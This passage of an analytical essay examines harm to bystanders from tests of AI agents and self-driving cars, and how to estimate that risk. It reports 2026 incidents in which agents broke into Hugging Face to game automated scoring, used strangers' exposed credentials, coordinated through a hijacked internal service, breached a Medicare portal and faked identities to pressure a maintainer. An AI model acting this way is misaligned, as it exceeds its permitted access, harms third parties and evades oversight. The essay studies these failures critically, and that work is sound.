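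OpenAI (2026) said in a public statement the next day that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and disclosed it publicly. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

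OpenAI had also missed earlier signs, which its technical report sets out:

- In late May an internal team saw agents using the internet when they should not have, and exchanging messages through a shared internal service that they had turned into a message board.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents probing the research network. Staff traced the activity to the same cybersecurity test that later led to the break-in. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
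- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of that internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier. The observation in May matters most for outsiders, because it meant that agents under test could already reach them. The leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered. Similarly, nobody at Uber was responsible for connecting the warning signs before the Tempe crash.

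OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' access keys in the spring, about two months before the company's first public statement. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used a key that a Hugging Face user had left exposed on the internet. On 26 May, other agents found six such keys and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no connection between these events and the July break-in.

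### People whose accounts the agents borrowed

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident. The accounts' login details were already exposed on the public internet. The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. They had got into "a few" more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services and said it was notifying the services' owners directly, so an account holder would depend on the service to pass the news on.

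The technical report describes two of the outsiders in more detail. One had an account on an unnamed storage platform, where the agents kept files from 9 to 13 July. The other was a customer of Modal, a company that rents out computing power. The agents took control of an application the customer ran and launched the attack on Hugging Face from it. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform "and isolation were not compromised in any way".

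People whose accounts an AI agent uses to attack others can be mistaken for the attacker, a risk that a pedestrian hit by a test car does not face. Until OpenAI came forward, the trail from Hugging Face led to other people's accounts, and a hurried investigator could have blamed one of those people.

### OpenAI's explanation and the replies to it

OpenAI's first explanation was that its models had been "hyperfocused" on finding a solution for ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and use weaknesses in software. The models had singled out Hugging Face as a place where solutions might be stored. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

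OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Such tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on their message board. The agents seldom gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Training had also rewarded similar shortcuts. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed".

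OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of those agents went on to join the attack on Hugging Face.

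They also corrected the usual account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents could already produce answers without solving the tasks, and they broke in mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked so that it would accept those answers. OpenAI gives the same motive and adds that its own version of the scoring never made the check the agents were trying to get past. The break-in therefore did not improve any test scores. OpenAI learned a good deal about its models, but much of the burden fell on Hugging Face.

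This explains the agents' actions better than it explains why OpenAI kept the test going, which was the critics' main focus. In July, AI executives pressed the company to explain how the hack had happened. OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete (Fortune, 2026). The report came five weeks after the first statement. Forlini notes that it left out the instructions given to the agents, and concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

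OpenAI had asked the outside researchers to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period includes the agents' most dramatic conduct but excludes the alerts of May and June and the week in which OpenAI did not know what had happened. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. The gap comes from the scope OpenAI set, and it is important because the company's decisions matter to outsiders at least as much as the agents' reasoning does.

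Schneier on Security asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The post compared the case to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. A reader replied that intent would be harder to prove in this case, which looked more like recklessness. That objection is reasonable, because the courts convicted Robert Morris on the grounds that he had meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he had not meant to do damage. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face as a target.

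The Alabama attorney general's office sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act, planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

OpenAI offered Hugging Face help with its defences, including access to models that it reserves for trusted security teams. OpenAI did not mention any payment in its statement. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration "on this and other topics". The two companies already worked together, which may have made a friendly settlement easier than it would be for a company with no ties to OpenAI.

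### Outsiders who heard weeks or months later

Hugging Face at least knew that something had happened. Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not.

Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute and failed. It then broke into the agency's Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this one had not been told to hack anything, so strict controls limited to hacking tests would not have applied to it.

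OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past tests and training runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, under the heading of a "security vulnerability", and nobody at the agency read it for almost 36 hours. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email was sent. The government was therefore responsible for some of the delay, but OpenAI could have telephoned the agency to report the breach.

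*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks after OpenAI's email and criticised the company's response. He said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI likewise said in its email that its review had found no sign of access to patients' records, though the agent had read parts of internal program files and left a small test file on the server. The breach is known to have taken up public servants' time, through overnight work by analysts, a taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies.

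Earlier in 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki, in events that closely resembled the run-up to the attack on Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune on 7 September that OpenAI had confirmed the hijacking only after a Reuters story, in which unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. A volunteer-run site like this has no forensic team, and if the employees are right, its owners could have had help much sooner.

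After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for similar cases. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three organisations whose real systems a Claude model had entered, the earliest in April. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they had access.

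In the most serious case, the exercise's fictional company had the same name as a real website. The model took credentials from the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. It continued even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another case, a model published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to go further into that company's network. A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it found signs that the target was real.

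Anthropic found all three cases by 24 July and sent notices to the organisations on 27 July. It reached two, neither of which had noticed anything, and was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. It was helping the first two with repairs but did not mention any payment. Once it knew of the cases, Anthropic gave notice quickly, and far faster than OpenAI notified Australia. But it did not say in its account whether anyone had told the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the malicious package. Those owners were also third parties, so the count of three affected organisations may be too low.

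Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That distinction matters to engineers who have to prevent another incident, but it makes little difference to a company whose database was accessed without permission. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

### A test with the door left open

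The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, gave its agents internet access because they needed it to download tools and the institute wanted realistic conditions. It did not expect the agents to approach people.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In ten of them, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. Constantin (2026) adds in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that the agent based the fake accounts on real people.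 The test therefore also involved people the agent never contacted.

The maintainer refused. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents. The outsiders were the test's last safeguard, as Vasquez was in Tempe, but they were unpaid and untrained and did not know a test was under way.

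AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving one of its machines on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within an hour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, it worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI found no resulting harm, although those users lost time and perhaps some trust in strangers who offer them code. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, had been too slow to reconsider.

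### Experiments run on strangers on purpose

In the cases so far, nobody planned to involve the people who were affected. Other experiments need strangers in order to work at all.

The best-known test took place on Reddit in r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments there written by language models, to find out whether AI could change people's minds. The models wrote as invented people, among them a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the reader's age, sex and politics from that person's earlier posts. The researchers said they had checked each comment before posting it, so the models were not acting on their own.

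The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and its users did not know they were in a study. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the users on 26 April. By then some users had confided in or argued with invented people. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the site's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit said it would make legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. Neither the university nor Reddit announced any payment to the users.

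Some agents contact strangers because the people running them set a broad goal without specifying how to pursue it. In December 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents work together on open-ended goals, asked its agents to do kind acts. One of them emailed a thank-you note to the programmer Rob Pike, who responded furiously in public. According to the organisers, agents in an earlier round had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of which contained factual errors. After Pike's complaint, the organisers told the agents not to send unsolicited email.

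In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used charting program, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then published an article that named him and attacked his character. Its operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. Shambaugh could respond to the article, but he could not make people forget it, and he had no way to know at the time whom to complain to.

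AI agents can also harm bystanders in ordinary use, outside any public test. In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency described an AI assistant that had removed another customer from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class, and could not undo the change (ASD, 2026).

The Zurich team planned its experiment and knew which forum it would use, so it could have asked the moderators first. OpenAI had no such chance with Hugging Face, because it did not foresee the break-in. The Zurich team also deceived people as part of its method, whereas a leak is a failure that a developer has good reason to prevent.

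### How this differs from a test on the road

When the Uber car hit Elaine Herzberg, the police knew within minutes where the crash happened, who was hurt and whose car it was. In the agent cases, outsiders had to wait much longer to learn the same kinds of facts.

| Test | First known effect on the outsider | Outsider told who was responsible | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days |
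| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | 10 September | 83 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April 2026 for the earliest | 27 July for the two it reached | Up to nearly four months |
| AISI, software maintainers | 25 to 28 July 2026 | By 4 August | At most 10 days |
| University of Zurich, forum users | November 2024 | 26 April 2025 | Up to almost six months |

The German wiki is missing because the published dates do not allow a calculation.

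A city can keep test cars to certain streets, so people who live elsewhere are safe from them. Distance does not protect people from tests of AI agents, and no one could have said in advance where the people exposed to these tests were. An agent on an American company's computers reached an Australian government server while looking for figures on medical spending. The real company in Anthropic's worst case became a target because of its name.

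Many victims will not notice an intrusion. Hugging Face had specialists and an automated alarm, but still needed a large effort to separate the steps that had worked from thousands that had failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. A dentist's practice or a volunteer's website would have had little chance of working out what had happened. For the same reason, nobody can treat the known cases as a full count. METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but the figure includes agents that only faked results or went against their users' wishes, and it omits any incidents that nobody found.

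Victims who notice an agent's activity may still be unable to tell who is responsible. Agents can work through other people's accounts, and in AISI's test one agent used an anonymity network. Hugging Face had an OpenAI address in its evidence, but its published disclosure did not name who was responsible. The clearest record of what an agent did, and why, is on the developer's computers, where the victim cannot read it.

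Tests of agents compare favorably in some respects with tests of self-driving cars. None of these cases is known to have injured anyone, and a company can replace a password or rebuild a server, though it cannot recall data that someone has copied. Developers also keep detailed records of what their agents do, which allowed Anthropic to find an April break-in when it searched its files in July. Uber had video of its safety drivers but seldom watched it. Such records help outsiders only if the developer searches them and passes on what it finds. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took four weeks to pass on what it had found.

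## Estimating the risk to third parties before a test

Whoever approves a public test needs an estimate of how much harm it could do to outsiders. At Uber, nobody had the job of making one, and most developers of AI agents assumed that their tests would not affect outsiders. The arithmetic is simple, but figures for rare and serious harm are hard to find.

### Exposure, rate and severity

A developer can estimate the risk by multiplying exposure (how much the system operates near outsiders) by the rate of harmful events and by their severity. Suppose the developer plans to drive a prototype 50,000 miles in a city. Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same 220.6 million miles as its driverless taxis would have had 81 crashes that injured a pedestrian, or about 0.37 per million miles. If the prototype is as safe as those drivers, the developer should expect 0.018 such crashes, or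 about one chance in 54. If it is ten times as dangerous, the chance rises to about one in six.

Calculating the risk separately for each class of severity is better than merging the classes into one score, because a merged score depends on someone's judgment of how many bruises equal a death.

The number of incidents depends on exposure as much as on the incident rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated vehicles in the United States had 9.4 incidents involving injury or property damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Their mileage grew from about 57 million to 187 million over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, from roughly 540 to 1,010, even though the cars became safer per mile. These totals are approximate because the mileage figures are extrapolations.

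Injuries to bystanders need to be counted separately because many automated cars drive empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 2,450 crashes that operators reported to the federal government. About 52 per cent of the driverless cars were empty when they crashed, compared with 3 per cent of the cars with a supervisor. This distorts comparisons with human drivers, whose cars always have someone inside to injure. In the sample that Jang compared with human crashes, 28 per cent of driverless crashes injured someone, against 66 per cent of human ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44 per cent and closed about 42 per cent of the gap.

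A car without passengers is no less dangerous to pedestrians than an occupied one. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles in California without a passenger, so everyone at risk on those miles is outside the car.

### How much a clean record proves

A developer often has no harmful events to count, only a number of miles without one. The rule of three shows how much such a record proves: after N trials without an event, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/N. For deaths per mile, the derivation runs as follows:

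- If the chance of a death in any one mile is p, the chance of driving N miles without a death is (1 − p)^N.
- The upper bound is the value of p at which so long a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time: (1 − p)^N = 0.05.
- Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/N.

After 50,000 miles without a death, the upper bound on the death rate is 3/50,000 per mile, or 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, projected a US average of 1.10 for 2025 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The clean record is therefore compatible with a car about 5,500 times as deadly as average. Nobody expects a test car to be that dangerous, but the reasons for expecting it to be safer have to come from something other than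 the mileage.

| Miles without a death | Highest death rate not ruled out, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| 380,000 (Tesla's unsupervised robotaxis, July 2026) | 790 | 720 |
| 560,000 (Uber's laps in Tempe before the crash) | 540 | 490 |
| 273 million | 1.10 | 1 |

The Uber figure assumes that each of the company's roughly 50,000 trips on the Tempe route was a full 11.2-mile lap. Even that much driving on one set of streets could not have shown that the car was anywhere near as safe as an ordinary driver. According to the law firm Covington, California requires at least 100,000 test miles before a light vehicle enters driverless commercial service. Meeting that minimum would leave the bound at 3,000.

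In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation with the 2013 death rate and arrived at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death, even if another driver caused it, raises the distance needed to about 430 million miles. Measuring a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles.

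The national average is also a crude benchmark. NHTSA's estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. A developer would need about 640 million miles without a death to show that its system matched Rhode Island's rate, and about 190 million to show that it matched New Mexico's. These rates include deaths of people inside vehicles. If pedestrians and cyclists made up a fifth of the deaths, showing that the system matched the national rate for them alone would take nearly 1.4 billion miles without such a death.

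All these calculations assume that each mile is an independent trial of the same system. But developers often change their software, and an old version's record may not apply to a new one.

Short tests are much better at revealing frequent faults than rare ones. A fault that appears once every 10,000 miles on average has a 99 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could also put useful upper limits on the rates of injuries and ordinary crashes, if the cars had none in that distance. A short test can therefore show whether a car often brakes for shadows or clips kerbs, but not whether it will kill someone once every 50 million miles on average.

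Developers also need other evidence of the risk. Engineers can examine the design for hazards, which at Uber would have meant asking how the software handled people who crossed away from a crosswalk. They can also stage the dangerous encounter on a track. A thousand crossings by a dummy without a collision would put an upper limit of about 3 per 1,000 on the failure rate for crossings of that kind, which is far more informative than 1,000 miles of quiet traffic. Simulation can test more variations, but only of the kinds its builders have thought of. Where the chance of failure remains unknown, a developer can reduce the potential harm by driving slowly or at hours when few people are around. Kalra and Paddock warned that some uncertainty would remain even with better methods.

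### What the crash records show

Waymo has now driven about as far as the rule of three requires. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that Waymo's cars had covered 271 million driverless miles by September 2026 and had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The cars drove most of those miles for a taxi service already open to the public, so that record could not have informed the decision to open the service.

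Waymo's data to March 2026 includes separate figures for the people with the least protection. The table compares the number of crashes that injured someone with the number Waymo would expect from human drivers over 220.6 million miles in the same areas.

| Crash involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian | 81 | 6 | 93% |
| A cyclist | 56 | 9 | 84% |
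| A motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% |

Empty seats cannot explain these reductions, since the injured people were mostly outside the car. Waymo had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 50. This comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, so it does not measure the death rate.

Waymo chose the method, and its most debatable choice was to raise the human rate for injury crashes because drivers fail to report an estimated 32 per cent of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73 per cent, rather than 82 per cent.

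The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, carried out an independent check. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates of reportable crashes per million miles as 1.28 for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this was based on only about 555,000 miles. At the average human rate for the four cities, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would change the result substantially.

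Liability claims are another source of evidence, because they come from people who say the car harmed them or their property. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study in which Waymo's cars, over 25.3 million miles, had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

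There is now strong evidence that one mature system injures fewer bystanders than human drivers do, at least on the mapped city streets where it operates. That evidence does not extend to other companies' prototypes, for which figures are scarce. Carrier Management (2026) reports that IIHS found 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, and judged 22 per cent of them serious enough to report to the police. Waymo accounted for 89 of these more serious crashes, Cruise for 50, Zoox for 10 and all other companies for 10. The researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies because only Waymo had published enough mileage data. Someone deciding whether to admit a new developer's test cars therefore has the least data about them, even though they need the most scrutiny.

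The raw counts include crashes that the automated car did nothing to cause. In July 2026, a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a stationary Waymo. The federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, classifies this as a Waymo crash with a serious injury. Counting every such crash is still sensible for a first estimate, because it keeps the developer from deciding who was at fault.

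Operators also write the descriptions in these reports. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes from the descriptions and checked the results against the data fields on the same forms. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. A reviewer who relies on the descriptions could make the same mistake.

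### Why disengagement counts mislead

When there are too few crashes to give a reliable rate, developers and journalists often use disengagements, the occasions when a safety driver takes over or the system gives up control. A low number per thousand miles can mean that the system has improved, that the developer chose easier roads, or that the safety drivers were slow to step in.

The Tempe crash shows how badly the measure can fail. The software misjudged Elaine Herzberg's path for seconds before the car hit her, yet until an instant before impact the trip would have counted as driving without a disengagement. A vigilant driver who took over ten times on the same route would have produced a worse figure than a driver who watched television and never took over.

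Analysts also can't observe what would have happened without a takeover. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers reconstruct afterwards whether the car would have crashed. These reconstructed collisions are more useful than a bare count of takeovers, especially if the analyst records who would have been hit and at what speed. But they depend on assumptions about how the other people would have moved, and usually on the developer's own simulator. They also leave out any failure that neither the driver nor the software noticed.

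### A numerical limit: rocket launches

No US rule sets a general numerical limit on the risk that a road test may impose on bystanders. Rocket launches do have one. Under eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, a federal regulation, a company may launch only if its calculated risks stay below these limits:

| People at risk | Expected casualties among the whole group, per launch | Chance that any one person becomes a casualty, per launch |
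|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Workers at neighbouring launch operations | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

At the limit for the public, 10,000 launches would cause one casualty on average. A casualty in this field means a death or a serious injury, roughly one that needs hospital treatment. People in aircraft have a separate limit.

The collective limit in one column restricts the total harm, while the individual limit in the other stops an operator from keeping that total low by concentrating the risk on a few people who live nearby. Road testing can concentrate risk in the same way, as it did in Tempe, where people who lived along Uber's test loop encountered far more than their share of test cars.

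A new rocket is unreliable, and a few flights are not enough to show otherwise. The operator can still meet the limit by flying over areas with few people. If a rocket has a one-in-five chance of failing, it may launch as long as the expected harm is no more than 5 casualties per 10,000 failures. The same approach suits any unfinished system whose reliability nobody can yet demonstrate.

The regulation also requires protection against rare disasters. One way to comply is to show that no reasonably foreseeable type of failure, in any significant period of flight, would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties if it happened. The FAA, the aviation regulator that licenses launches, calls this measure "conditional expected casualties". It leaves out the probability of the failure, so an operator cannot meet the limit by arguing that a catastrophe is unlikely. An operator can also comply by using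 a system that can abort the flight, or by demonstrating reliability that the regulator accepts.

The figures reflect a judgement about how much risk is tolerable. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety (IAASS) recommends limiting the added risk to a reasonable fraction of what outsiders already face from other transport, and keeping it low enough that a public casualty is unlikely for many years.

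The launch limit would be hard to apply to road tests. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about 0.23 crashes per million miles that seriously injure or kill someone. At that rate, a car would reach a limit of 1 in 10,000 after about 435 miles. Waymo's own cars would reach it after about 7,400. Both figures include harm to people inside vehicles, which a limit for bystanders would leave out. Road tests also have no natural unit like a single launch, so a regulator would have to choose between a limit per mile, per year or per test programme. A limit per mile would let the total harm grow with the fleet.

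### What to count for an AI agent

Tests of agents have no unit of exposure equivalent to the mile. Runs, each a single attempt by one agent at one task, vary too much to fill that role. Some last minutes and others days, and OpenAI found that some agents took greater risks the longer they worked. In many runs, the agent also has no way to reach anything outside the test environment.

The figures from 2026 show how much the choice of unit matters. At the UK's AI Security Institute, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Anthropic found three cases in 141,006 runs, or about 0.002 per cent. The institute gave its agents open internet access and counted every hostile action, while Anthropic searched an archive of runs for organisations whose systems an agent had entered. The difference in rates therefore does not mean that Anthropic's agents were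 thousands of times safer.

A better measure of exposure is the number of runs, or hours, in which an agent could reach something outside the test environment. During that time, a developer can count actions that have an outside effect, such as logging in with somebody else's credentials, sending a message, publishing code or changing a file. Blocked attempts are worth counting separately because they are the closest equivalent to near misses. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* shows how to express the result for cars, as the number of incidents of a given type per unit of use in a calendar year, among a given type of system. For agents, the rate might be the number of unauthorised logins per 1,000 hours of internet access each month.

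Severity needs its own scale, because a count of casualties would put nearly every known case at zero. Four classes would cover the cases so far:

| Class | Effect on the outsider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lost time or annoyance | Emails full of errors sent to charities |
| 2 | Unauthorised access, with no known loss of personal data | The Medicare statistics portal |
| 3 | Private data copied, or systems that need rebuilding | Hugging Face |
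| 4 | Injury, or permanent loss of data or money | None known from the 2026 tests |

The estimate should give the number of people affected alongside the class of incident. One intrusion at a company that stores records for thousands of clinics could matter more than a hundred intrusions elsewhere.

The rule of three applies to these counts as it does to cars. If 1,000 comparable runs with internet access produce no outside action, the true rate could still be 3 per 1,000, and a programme of 100,000 such runs could produce 300. But the rule holds only if someone notices every event. People rarely overlook a fatal crash, but Anthropic did not discover an April intrusion until July. If monitoring catches a fraction d of events, N runs with no detected events limit the rate to about 3/(d × N). If it catches one event in five, the bound is five times as high.

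The record is even weaker evidence when the model changes. The AI Security Institute's earlier agents behaved well, but they were less capable, so their behaviour was poor evidence of how an agent that could invent identities and pressure a software maintainer would behave.

### When copies fail together

The rule of three also assumes that trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. This is only roughly true of cars. Every car in a fleet may have the same flaw, but the cars drive on different streets and encounter different pedestrians, which usually spreads the failures out. A thousand copies of one AI model, however, may receive the same instructions and run in the same test environment, with the same gap in its restrictions. If one copy finds and uses the gap, others probably will too.

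AI agents can also share what they find with each other. Of the 1,200 OpenAI agents that exchanged messages in July 2026, about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each agent had joined independently with a probability of 1 in 100, about 12 would have joined.

Correlation makes a clean record less informative. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a set of grouped trials is worth with the formula N / (1 + (m − 1)r), where N is the number of runs, m is the number in each batch, and r is the correlation between two runs in the same batch, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for runs that always succeed or fail together. Take 100,000 clean runs in 100 batches of 1,000:

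| Correlation within a batch | Equivalent independent trials | Approximate upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,100 | 33 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 3 in 100 |

A correlation of only 0.01 raises the bound elevenfold. Nobody knows the correlation for a new model or can estimate it from a record with no failures, so a cautious reviewer would count batches instead of runs.

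Correlation also changes how the harm is spread over time. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking out on a given day. The expected number of breakouts is one a day, whatever the correlation. If the agents fail independently, more than five will rarely break out on the same day. If they always fail together, there are no breakouts on 999 days out of 1,000, on average, and all 1,000 agents break out on the remaining day. The expected number hides this difference, and a developer whose agents fail together should expect a long quiet period before they all break out.

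The conditional limit for rocket launches suits this problem because it assumes the failure has happened. For agents, the reviewer would assume that every copy in a batch has found the same way to escape, then estimate which outsiders the copies could reach before someone stopped them and what harm they could do. The estimate has to include every copy, even though a batch of 1,000 may count as only one trial as evidence of safety. The developer can reduce the estimated harm without knowing the chance of an escape, by running fewer copies at once or preventing them from exchanging messages.

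## Whether the risk may be imposed without consent

Estimating that a risk is low does not by itself give a developer the right to impose it. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that nearly always succeeds. A developer testing a self-driving car cannot ask for consent from everyone who might step into the road, and it endangers them for the sake of its own project.

Ordinary drivers also put pedestrians at risk without asking them. The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* observes that people find it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. Real driving falls between the two: by the human crash rates that Waymo uses for comparison, a ten-mile city trip has about a 1 in 270,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian. If every risk required consent, nobody could drive. The dispute is over which risks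 require consent, and what can replace it when asking is impossible.

Philosophers have made limited progress on whether a risk may be imposed without consent. *Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that ethical theories deal at length with harming people but only briefly with exposing them to a chance of harm. Steigleder writes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks respect people's rights have not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

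### Treating bystanders as research subjects

Millar and Heppner want developers to follow the ethics of medical trials. Their proposal covers any "safety-critical" technology, meaning one whose use poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, even when it works as intended. They borrow three principles from medicine:

- **Informed consent.** The developer tells people that they are subjects of an experiment, describes its nature and purpose, explains the foreseeable risks and gives them a real chance to opt out. The usual software licence agreement would not be enough.
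- **Standard of care.** Medical researchers may not normally withhold an established treatment in order to try a new one. Likewise, a developer should leave proven safeguards in place, such as the Volvo emergency braking that Uber switched off.
- **Reporting of harm.** Drug companies must report serious adverse reactions. Developers would do the same, and might have to halt a test once the harm passed an agreed threshold.

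The argument for requiring consent is that a pedestrian near a prototype faces the same kind of danger as a volunteer in a drug trial, but with less information and no chance to refuse. Medicine adopted its consent rule after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Borenstein and colleagues describe road testing as a large-scale experiment without "anything close to informed consent" from the citizens of the cities where it takes place.

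The consent principle is the hardest of the three to apply. Millar and Heppner apply it to the users in Facebook's mood experiment, whom the company could have asked for consent on screen. They do not explain how a developer would ask a pedestrian, who could opt out only by staying off the street.

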